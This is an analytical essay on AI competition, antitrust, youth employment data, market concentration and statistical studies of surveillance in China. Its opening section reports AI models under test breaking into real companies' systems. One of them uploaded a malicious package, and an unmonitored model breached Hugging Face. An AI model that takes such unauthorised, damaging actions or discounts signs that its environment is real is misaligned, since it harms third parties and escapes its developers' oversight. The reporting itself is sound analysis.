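In the summer of 2026, AI models broke into real organisations' systems while their developers were testing them. Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to hide their actions. CNN reported in August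 that a Meta model had also hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies' systems.

In the same period, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

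All of these were accidents, but whether competition helped cause them is much less clear. Nothing made public so far shows a manager rejecting, for lack of time, an engineer's proposal to cut the test machines off from the internet. In the Uber case, a manager had warned the unit's leaders in writing five days before the crash, but no comparable warning has surfaced for these accidents.

There is some circumstantial evidence that competition led developers to rush. Four competing developers suffered similar failures within a few months, which suggests a shared cause. That cause could be haste, but it could also be inexperience, since no company had previously tested models this good at hacking. Developers in a close race also have an obvious reason to leave out monitoring that adds a fifth to the cost of training. Pachocki, however, attributed the omission to a misjudgement, not to cost.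 Robinson cited the Hugging Face breach when he criticised OpenAI, but he was criticising the company's general method of learning from failures, not a particular decision to hurry.

The companies tightened their controls only after the break-ins. This is consistent with a race in which no company wants to take a precaution before it is clearly necessary, but industries with little competition also tend to improve safety after accidents.

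### Could the companies slow down together?

If each company fears that the others will overtake it, an agreement to slow down together should suit them all. American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky, because it prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably. A joint delay would give customers fewer or later products, much like an agreement to limit production. A company that decides on its own to slow down does not break this law, even if a rival happens to do the same.

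Good intentions are not a reliable defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by engineers before the US Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous construction. The court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger, and said such arguments belonged before Congress.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman replied that safety work didn't need to wait for one. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, on 18 September 2026. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement.

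Customers sued over public statements alone, so the legal danger is more than an excuse. A court may still reject their claim, because several executives can favour a slowdown without agreeing to one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators on what companies may discuss.

Altman's reply is right about much of what Askell and colleagues recommended. Companies can generally share research on safeguards, let in outside assessors and warn each other about vulnerabilities without agreeing to delay anything. But a joint pause would probably need either government approval or a law that applied to every developer. Anthropic favours such rules in its own policy, arguing that third parties should judge the safety of all the leading developers' models.

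Companies can partly avoid the problem by publishing promises. Anthropic, for example, has said it will match its competitors' protections if all of them are strong, and another company could make the same promise without a meeting or a contract. But the subscribers' lawsuit cites public statements as evidence of collusion, so a company's lawyers may now advise against publishing such a promise.

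## Payroll and hiring data on job losses

Competition also influences whom companies hire. If one accounting firm uses AI to prepare tax returns and cuts its prices, its rivals must cut costs too, and the easiest way may be to hire fewer junior accountants. This can happen without any manager wishing anyone harm. The job losses that Zwetsloot and Dafoe mentioned come about in this way, as capital (here, software and the computers that run it) replaces labour.

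### Why automation doesn't always reduce employment

Economists often treat a job as a bundle of tasks, as Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo did in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). When a machine takes over some tasks, an employer needs fewer people for the same output, which economists call displacement. But lower costs can attract more customers, and the employer then needs more people for the tasks the machine can't do. New technology also creates tasks that nobody did before, such as checking what an AI has produced.

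Suppose an accounting firm needs 20% fewer hours of work for each client. It will need as many staff as before if it gains 25% more clients, because

0.8 × 1.25 = 1

If an accounting firm spends 20% less time on each client and gains only 10% more clients, it will need 12% fewer hours of work. Theory alone can't predict whether total hours will rise or fall, because that depends on how many more people want accountants at the lower price. Even if total employment doesn't fall, a bookkeeper who loses a job may not be qualified for the new ones.

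Some evidence from before ChatGPT suggests that the gains can be larger. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, found that French companies increased both sales and employment after adopting AI. Employment grew with uses such as computer security and shrank with uses such as administration. However, these companies may have taken customers from rivals that then cut jobs, so their growth doesn't establish that total employment rose. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concluded that it was too early to determine the total effect.

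### The American payroll study

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which handles payroll for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million workers a month at the same set of companies from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that current AI can perform or assist, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

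They found no widespread job losses. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11%, while it grew by about 10% in the other three. The gap is therefore

1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

The study's estimate has risen with each version, but partly because the method changed. The first version, in August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline, and three months later Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) put it at 16%. Both figures adjusted for shocks to individual companies, whereas the latest figure of 19% is a simple comparison. By that simple comparison, the gap was already 15% in July 2025, so it widened by four points in eleven months, rather than the six points suggested by comparing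 13% with 19%.

The gap opened because companies hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Since 2022, young workers in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them. Base pay has barely diverged, though the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used records of conversations with Claude to separate occupations in which people mostly hand tasks over to AI from those in which they work alongside it. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in occupations where people handed tasks over but showed no similar decline where AI mainly assisted them, as one would expect if AI were replacing junior staff. The researchers suggest that AI is better at replacing the textbook knowledge that new graduates have than knowledge gained from experience.

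### How to read a 19% gap

A relative gap doesn't reveal how many jobs disappeared. Each row below starts with 100 exposed jobs and 100 comparison jobs.

| Exposed jobs at the end | Comparison jobs at the end | Gap | Exposed jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 123.5 | 19% | 0 |
| 89 | 110 | 19% | 11 |
| 81 | 100 | 19% | 19 |

In the first row, nobody has lost a job, and exposed occupations have only missed growth elsewhere. The American data match the second row, where employment in exposed occupations also fell.

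People who change plans also count twice. If five would-be programmers become nurses instead, 100 jobs in each group turn into 95 and 105. The gap is then 9.5%, although total employment hasn't changed. Something like this may have happened in the United States, where growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the decline. The exposed jobs employed about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 in 2022, so the change for the whole age group was roughly

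0.57 × (−11%) + 0.43 × 10% ≈ −2%

This also explains why national employment figures can look healthy. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample. If exposed jobs had grown as fast as the others, employment in the sample would be at most about 1.2% higher.

### Interest rates, the pandemic and remote work

Critics had other explanations for the 2025 results. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates, which the US central bank began raising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar on the factor in question. The estimates below compare employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, again for workers aged 22 to 25.

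| Adjustment | Gap (percentage points) | Approximate margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | ± 7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | ± 8 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | 15.2 | ± 9 |
| Whether the job can be done from home | 17.3 | ± 8 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | ± 10 |
| Interest rates, remote-work advertisements and degrees together | 8.0 | ± 11 |

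Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference, although the measure of sensitivity to them predates 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods. Adjusting for education makes a large difference, but the result is hard to interpret because exposed occupations employ many graduates. The adjustment rightly removes a separate cause if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, but it removes part of AI's own effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two estimates, and with all three adjustments the margin of error includes zero.

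A hiring boom during the pandemic also explains some of the decline. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell by about 30. About 13 points of that fall reversed the boom, and the other 17 took relative employment below its earlier level. The decline continued for more than three years after erasing the boom's gains, and leaving out computer occupations hardly changes it. But employment in exposed jobs had begun to decline relative to the least exposed before ChatGPT, so it is risky to attribute all of the decline since then to AI.

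Remote work could hurt young people by making them harder to train or their jobs easier to move abroad. But offshoring can't be the whole explanation, because young people's employment also grew more slowly where AI exposure was higher among jobs that mostly have to be done on site, such as those of bank tellers, receptionists and filing clerks. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler give remote work a larger role. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), they found that it accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with the payroll data and still found a link to AI. The disagreement therefore probably comes from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job advertisements.

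Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations still fell by 10% to 13% under five other measures of exposure. But all of these measures estimate what AI could do in a job, not what an employer has bought. ADP withholds its clients' names, so the economists couldn't check which ones had adopted AI. They found the sharpest declines in states where people use Claude most, though those states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies.

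A bigger concern is that ADP's clients may not represent the country, since they are larger than average and employ more people in exposed jobs. In a national census survey covering 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was only 2.2 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The two sources give similar gaps for professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They differ most on education, health and public administration, where exposed jobs grew faster in the survey. Changes in how the Census Bureau weighted the survey may account for part of the difference. The American finding is therefore much better supported for white-collar industries than for the economy as a whole.

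### Sweden, France and Canada

Swedish registers cover the entire workforce, so they avoid the problem of an unrepresentative sample. AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* describes a study that used them for 2019 to June 2025. Within the same employer, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations fell by 6.5% relative to less exposed ones. Comparing jobs within an employer controls for anything that affects all its staff equally, such as a fall in sales. Magnus Lodefalk, an economist at Örebro University, attributed part of the drop in youth employment to AI but blamed the overall decline in job advertisements mainly on a weak economy.

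In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, according to *Generative AI*, a note by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the central bank published in October 2026. Fewer contracts were ending too, and companies that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. This resembles the American pattern of fewer openings without a wave of dismissals. However, some of the young people who did not get permanent contracts may have found temporary work.

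*With the rise of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French statistics office INSEE, reports that employment in IT is declining in both France and the United States. The decline seems to fall mainly on young entrants. It is a sign of displacement because programming output has continued to grow, whereas a simple slump in demand would have reduced it.

Researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. Gizmodo reports that an Irish government study also found changes mainly in hiring and entry rather than displacement of existing staff.

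Canada is the main counterexample. Statistics Canada examined labour force surveys from January 2006 to August 2026 and found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). Among workers aged 15 to 29, the hiring rate in jobs with little exposure to AI fell from 4% in the six months before November 2022 to 3.3% in the six months before August 2026. In jobs that AI might replace, it fell only from 3.2% to 3%. If AI were the main cause of weak youth hiring, the rate should have fallen more in the jobs that AI might replace.

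Hiring in coding-intensive jobs in Canada fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had exceeded 5% around 2020 and 2021, so companies may have been correcting for hiring too many people. Tahsin Mehdi, a co-author of the study, said that US tariffs, immigration and rapid population growth make AI's role hard to isolate. Tariffs could also have reduced hiring in warehouses and factories enough to hide an effect of AI on office jobs. The 15-to-29 age group includes many students with part-time jobs, which could dilute an effect on new graduates.

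The Bank of Canada found that since 2019, highly exposed jobs have become harder for unemployed people to get relative to other jobs, while people already in exposed jobs have been about as likely to leave or lose them as other workers. This may not contradict Statistics Canada, because the two measure different things. If 100 openings attract 250 applicants instead of 200, an applicant's chance of success falls from 50% to 40%, even though companies hire as many people as before. Part of the difficulty may come from more competition for the same number of jobs.

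Employers' expectations are also mixed. Genre and Parpais describe a survey of about 7,000 French companies early in 2026 in which respondents expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. But in a euro-area survey that the Banque de France (2026) analysed, manufacturing and service companies that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. This may be because successful companies are more likely both to buy AI and to hire.

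### Labour's share of income and productivity

If employers replaced many workers with software, employees would receive a smaller share of national income. In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, according to the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

A low labour share of income fits the 2019 prediction, but the share can fall without displacement. If total pay starts at 50% of income and rises by 4% while total income rises by 5%, the share drops to 49.5%, even if every worker keeps their job and gets a raise. High profits at a few AI companies could have this effect. Labour's share of US income had also been declining for years before ChatGPT was released.

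Productivity figures show little sign of mass replacement. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026), which was at the low end of the range of growth rates for the previous two years. If AI were doing the work of many former employees, output per hour should have grown unusually fast. But a smaller effect could easily go unnoticed. If AI did all the work of the missing young employees in the payroll study, at most 1.2% of jobs, it would add only about a third of a percentage point a year to productivity growth over three and a half years, which is less than ordinary swings in the economy.

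### From fewer openings to lost income

The capability that the 2019 article supposed now exists for many office tasks, and statements by some employers show the incentive to use it. The heads of Shopify and Duolingo have told staff to turn to AI before hiring a person, and the global chairman of the accounting firm PwC said it had dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people because of AI, according to Gizmodo. Such statements need some caution, since AI is a more flattering reason for cutting jobs than falling sales, and the French Treasury noted that companies sometimes use it as a cover. However, *AI on the Horizon*, from the Canadian research organisation Signal49, cites official figures in which almost 90% of companies that had adopted AI reported no change in employment.

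There is now fairly good evidence that AI has contributed to fewer openings in AI-exposed jobs for workers in their early twenties in the United States and Sweden. The evidence is weaker for France, Britain and Ireland, and mixed for Canada. The American data show little effect on experienced workers so far, and none of these countries shows a general loss of jobs.

It is harder to tell how much the young people have lost. Payroll records don't follow someone whom a company never hired, so they don't show whether a graduate found an equally good job elsewhere or is unemployed. Past recessions suggest that a bad start can reduce later earnings. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (2012), by Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andreas Heisz, found that Canadians who graduated in a recession earned less for up to ten years. Hiring usually recovers after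 a recession, but companies that have learned to manage without junior staff may not start hiring them again.

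## Market data on concentration among AI companies

When employers replace staff with software, part of the money they spent on wages goes to AI companies. If only a few companies could supply the software, they could charge a lot for it or decide who may use it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought AI might lead to a market with so few suppliers if it brought increasing returns to scale.

### Why AI might favour big companies

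Increasing returns to scale mean that a company's cost per customer falls as the company grows. Training a model has this effect because the developer pays for it once, however many people use the model. Suppose training costs \$5 billion and serving a customer costs \$100 a year. To cover its costs in the first year, a developer with 100 million customers must earn \$150 from each, while one with 10 million must earn \$600.

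The number of developers that can survive also depends on the size of the market. If a billion customers each pay \$100 a year more than it costs to serve them, the market could support 20 developers that each spend \$5 billion a year on training. If training costs rose to \$50 billion a year, it could support only two. Models go out of date within months, so a developer has to keep spending to stay ahead.

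The data loop that Dafoe described in 2018 could also strengthen the leaders, but it seems weaker for language models than for search engines. DeepSeek nearly matched the best American models in January 2025 with far fewer users than OpenAI.

Developers also depend on the companies that control chips and data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from cloud companies, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent out computing power and also offer their own models, so they could favour those models or charge rival developers more.

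### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares in percent. For four companies with shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it is

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 3,000

A single company with the whole market would give an index of 10,000. The U.S. Department of Justice considers a market highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, though the threshold was 2,500 under its 2010 guidelines. A market between 1,000 and 1,800 is moderately concentrated, according to The Fashion Law's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*. U.S. agencies presume that a merger in a highly concentrated market is harmful if it adds more than 100 points. A merger between the two smallest companies in the example would add 400.

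The index can miss power that a company gains by buying a customer or supplier. If a model developer buys a company that makes coding software, developers' shares of the model market stay the same at first, but rival developers may lose a customer.

### Shares from chips to chatbots

The table gives recent shares for five parts of the industry. Where the index is marked "at least", it leaves out companies whose shares are unknown.

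| Market | Largest shares | Date | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, by computing power | Nvidia over 60% | January 2026 | at least 3,600 |
| Chip manufacture for other companies | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9% | second quarter of 2026 | about 5,350 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | third quarter of 2026 | about 1,360 |
| Models, by business spending | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | late 2025 | at least 2,770 |
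| Chatbots, by website visits | ChatGPT about 65%, Gemini just over 20% | January 2026 | at least 4,600 |

The figure for AI chips comes from Epoch AI, which found that Google's and Amazon's own chips supplied much of the remaining computing power. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), in *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* ("Nvidia's moat under siege"), put Nvidia's share of the market at about 90%. The two estimates may differ because Google has used most of its chips itself, so they add to the world's computing power but hardly appear in sales. Chip companies also don't consistently publish sales figures, and most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. The market would still be highly concentrated on either estimate.

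Nvidia's prices are the clearest sign of market power in AI. Huxiu reports that Nvidia's profit margin is about 75%, roughly 20 percentage points above its closest competitor's. At that margin, a chip that sells for \$30,000 costs about \$7,500 to supply. At the competitor's margin of about 55%, Nvidia would sell the same chip for about \$16,700. Scarcity may explain part of the difference, because cloud companies are building data centres faster than chipmakers can fill them.

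Nvidia's rivals are growing. AMD's data centre revenue more than doubled in a year to \$6.7 billion a quarter, and about 150 companies are developing AI chips. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) estimates that the chips Broadcom shipped for Google in the third quarter of 2026 had twice the total computing power of those it shipped in the second. But *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Charlene Chen, 2026) reports that Nvidia's dominance was also spreading from training models to running them.

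TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, manufactures for Nvidia and most of its main rivals, so it can prosper whichever of them wins. Its market share reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter, up from about half in 2019 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). The Chinese financial site JRJ (金融界, 2026) lists its competitors' shares. These figures cover all chips, and TSMC's share of the most advanced ones is probably higher. Monica Chen (2026), in *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*, reports that the company has become more open about the bargaining power its position gives it.

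Cloud computing is less concentrated. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), which uses figures from Synergy Research Group, reports that Amazon's share fell by three percentage points in a year while Google's rose by three. SpaceX and Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time, with 3% and 2% of the market. According to TechInsights' *Cloud Market Share Trends*, the combined share of the three largest companies rose from 61% to 63% in the two years to late 2025. A year later, it was back to about 61%.

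National markets can be more concentrated than the world market. In July 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30–40% of the British cloud market. Those two shares alone add between 1,800 and 3,200 points to the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. Fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year.

Ownership of AI hardware is more concentrated than the cloud market, and its concentration has increased. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter of all computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

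The figures for models and chatbots are much weaker, and no regulator appears to publish better ones. The shares of business spending on models come from Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, the company it ranked first. Menlo's estimates suggest that leadership can change quickly, since it estimated that OpenAI had half the market in 2023 and Anthropic 12%. The chatbot shares come from Similarweb, a web analytics company, which put ChatGPT at about 87% a year earlier. These shares are based on website visits, so they leave out phone apps and the AI that Google and Microsoft build into products people already use. Reliable market share figures don't seem to exist for most other applications, such as AI for lawyers or doctors.

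### Competition between models

Independent rankings show close competition among the leading AI companies. On 18 November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI. As a coding agent, it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at roughly half the cost per task. Three weeks earlier, another Google model had taken first place. Such a quick change in the lead suggests that no company has an unbeatable advantage from its size. But rankings measure quality, not sales, and a company can dominate a market even when its rivals' products are almost as good.

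Prices have also fallen fast. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster than that, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a 750-fold drop. A company that can make do with last year's level of ability therefore has little to fear from a monopolist, but one that always needs the best model may not save anything, because the estimate tracks the price of a fixed level of ability rather than the price of the newest product.

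Open-weight models limit prices further, because a customer can run one without paying its developer. According to The Record, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported on 20 November that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise. These models are some months behind the best closed ones, so they limit prices for routine work more than for the hardest tasks. Running an open-weight model still requires chips, so free models can increase demand for Nvidia's products.

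### Spending, investments and acquisitions

The cost of computing power is the strongest reason to expect fewer competitors. Chip purchases alone came to tens of billions of dollars a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. In February 2026, Amazon expected to spend about \$200 billion that year on data centres and other capital projects, and Google's parent company expected to spend \$175–185 billion, amounts that few companies could match from their own profits.

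Newcomers have raised the money from investors instead, but that funding may not last. John Dinsdale, Synergy's chief analyst, told Haranas that many recent entrants to cloud computing would find profitability "a huge challenge" and that he expected consolidation. For now, no model developer controls most of the hardware. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading American developers, including OpenAI, together probably used less than half.

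Many competing AI companies also invest in or buy from each other. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to \$5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia agreed to invest up to \$10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy \$30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. Anthropic also has about \$400 billion of commitments tied to Google's chips, and OpenAI plans to buy the chips too, according to Parekh (2026), in *Google’s TPU Moment, with OpenAI, Oracle & Anthropic*.

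Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied earlier deals of this kind that Microsoft made with OpenAI, and that Amazon and Google made with Anthropic. In January 2025 they reported that the developers had to spend much of the investment on their partners' cloud services, and warned that the deals could make it harder to switch supplier. They did not find that anyone had broken the law. The deals may also have increased competition, because Anthropic might never have become a serious rival to OpenAI without money from Amazon and Google.

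Large customers have some power over Nvidia in turn. Epoch AI (2026) attributes about half of Nvidia's data centre revenue to its four or five biggest customers. Several of them design their own chips, so they can threaten to buy less.

Acquisitions can make it harder for developers to reach customers. SpaceX, which merged with the model developer xAI in February 2026, later bought the coding tool Cursor and had renamed it Grok Build by early December, according to DevOps.com. Cursor had let programmers choose between models from several developers, and the House report lists its maker among the users of Chinese models. SpaceX now has a reason to steer those programmers to its own Grok models. The purchase hardly affects the index of concentration among model developers, at least until the programmers switch.

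Developers also keep some of their best models from the public. The Google model that ranked first on 28 October was available only to selected users. Rankings of publicly available models may therefore understate a leader's advantage, and a developer that chooses its customers controls access even if it charges them little. Safety can be a good reason for such limits, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 over security worries, but a customer who is refused access can't easily tell whether safety was the reason.

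### Economies of scale or company decisions

Chip manufacture fits the predicted mechanism best. A factory for advanced chips costs tens of billions of dollars, and a manufacturer with more orders can spread that cost over more chips. In August 2018 GlobalFoundries, then one of TSMC's main competitors, stopped developing the most advanced chips because they were too expensive. This happened before the Lawfare article and years before ChatGPT. AI has since brought more orders to an industry that already favoured its largest producer, so chip manufacture is weaker evidence that AI itself creates increasing returns.

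Nvidia owes its position partly to the AI software that programmers have written for its chips since long before the current boom. Rivals have to persuade them to rewrite it. Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, which makes the equipment that connects chips in data centres, also helped. Nvidia then tried to buy Arm, whose chip designs many of its competitors use, but abandoned the deal in 2022 after the FTC sued to stop it. This shows that a regulator can prevent some concentration even in an industry with strong economies of scale.

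In cloud computing, the CMA blamed company decisions as well as high fixed costs. It objected to fees for moving data to another provider, and to Microsoft charging more for some of its software when customers run it on a competitor's cloud. Microsoft could change that practice without making its data centres less efficient.

The most thorough court findings concern Google's search engine, which handled about 90% of American searches. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, partly through deals that made it the default on phones and browsers. Google paid \$26.3 billion for such deals in 2021. Mehta found that data from more users helped Google improve its results, and that the deals kept rivals from getting enough users to do the same. Google's executives had therefore chosen to protect a real data advantage with contracts. In September 2025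 Mehta banned exclusive deals, including for the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data. He refused to make it sell its Chrome browser, and took into account that AI chatbots had begun to compete with search.

No comparable ruling appears to have found a monopoly in AI models. The subscribers' lawsuit over a slowdown alleges collusion rather than monopolization. Government policy may shape that market more than the courts do. After years of US export controls and Chinese support for local chipmakers, analysts expect Chinese companies to supply 90% of the AI chips in China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. The House chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure on security grounds. If Congress agreed, the law would remove some of the American developers'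 cheapest competitors from those markets, regardless of the developers' own economies of scale.

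## Statistical studies of AI surveillance and political control

Governments regulate AI companies and also buy from them. In China, police forces and other agencies publish many of their contracts for facial recognition, so economists can test whether the technology helps an authoritarian government control its people.

The 2019 article's prediction about privacy concerned control over personal data, whereas Dafoe's 2018 warning about "reinforced totalitarianism" concerned political power. Either harm can occur without the other, as when people lose a lot of privacy to advertisers but can still vote out their government.

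### The trade in personal data

AI can extract more from information that people have already made public. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave language models comments by 520 Reddit users. GPT-4 correctly guessed details such as a writer's location, age or income about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. By 2020, the American company Clearview AI had copied more than three billion photographs from websites, and it sold police a tool for matching a stranger's face to those photographs.

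AI has also made some data more valuable. Reuters reported in February 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about \$60 million a year to train AI on its users' posts.

However, the trade in personal data is older than these systems, and smartphones and online advertising probably explain most of its growth. No study of privacy appears to have separated AI's contribution from theirs, though economists have tried to do this for jobs.

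Government agencies buy this data too. In 2018 the US Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get records of a person's past movements from a phone company. Some agencies have argued that the ruling doesn't cover data that anyone can buy. In January 2024 Senator Ron Wyden published a letter confirming that the National Security Agency was buying some records of Americans' internet use without a warrant. That April the House of Representatives passed a bill to restrict such purchases, but the Senate never voted on it.

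AI makes purchased data more useful to governments because software can combine millions of location records, posts and purchases, far more than analysts could read. Anthropic tried to keep mass domestic surveillance out of its work for the Pentagon. In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department planned to use AI to find foreign students whose social media posts appeared to support Hamas and cancel their visas. Monitoring political opinions in this way is closer to Dafoe's concern than to the 2019 article's.

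### What Chinese police bought after protests

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI and authoritarian rule strengthen each other. They searched nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 facial recognition companies, and found about 28,000 by police and other security agencies. One 2018 purchase was for a system covering at least 30 million people. They counted 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 in a database of news reports, then matched purchases to unrest in each prefecture, an administrative area that usually includes a city and its surroundings.

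Security agencies bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. About 18 more incidents in a quarter led to roughly 0.7 more contracts. These increases equal one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) in unrest and about 0.20 standard deviations in purchases. The average prefecture had 2.4 incidents and signed 1.7 such contracts a quarter.

Something else could have caused both the unrest and the purchases. An economic boom, for example, could have led to land disputes and also increased the police budget. The economists therefore predicted local unrest from the weather, which affects whether people gather outdoors but which officials can't control. A statistical procedure selected the predictors from 18 weather measurements, combined with one another and with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Using only the unrest predicted this way, the economists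 estimated an effect of 0.35 to 0.38.

The larger estimate is less reliable than it looks, because the procedure divides the data at random and the median estimate over 100 divisions was only 0.24. Weather alone also predicted little, so the method relies on both local storms and the timing of unrest elsewhere in the country. But both methods give estimates in the same direction, and police also bought more surveillance cameras after unrest. A year after buying facial recognition, police were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

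### Whether the purchases reduced unrest

Police buy facial recognition where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the technology causes protests. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that favours protest led to less unrest where police had already bought more of the technology. In a prefecture with an average amount, a one-standard-deviation improvement in protest weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Each additional standard deviation of past purchases reduced that effect by 0.23, or about a quarter:

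0.23 / 0.92 ≈ 25%

Where police had bought both cameras and facial recognition, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone made no clear difference.

The estimate of a quarter is imprecise. It narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance in the simplest version of the analysis, but meets it when the economists adjust for population. As a check, they looked at facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, and found no clear effect on unrest. This suggests that police use of the technology matters, rather than good local government in general, but the difference between the estimates for police and for other public bodies could be due to chance.

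The measure of unrest also depends on news reports. If police with better technology prevent reporting as well as protests, the study would overstate the effect on protests. The economists found similar levels of unrest in other sources, including Radio Free Asia, and similar effects for more and less sensitive types of unrest, so censorship probably doesn't explain the whole result. No independent reanalysis seems to have been published.

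The companies benefited too. Within two years of winning their first security contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, they had produced about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers. Beraja and colleagues call this cycle "AI-tocracy", but they don't claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

### Surveillance exports

Some of these companies also sell abroad. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI between 2008 and 2021. Chinese companies made 250 of them and American companies 215. China's surveillance AI sales favoured autocracies and weak democracies more than its sales of other advanced technologies did, whereas American sales showed no such bias.

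Autocracies and weak democracies were about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in a year when their unrest was one standard deviation higher. Established democracies showed no such pattern, although they bought more surveillance AI overall, averaging 18 deals per country compared with 8.5 for autocracies and weak democracies.

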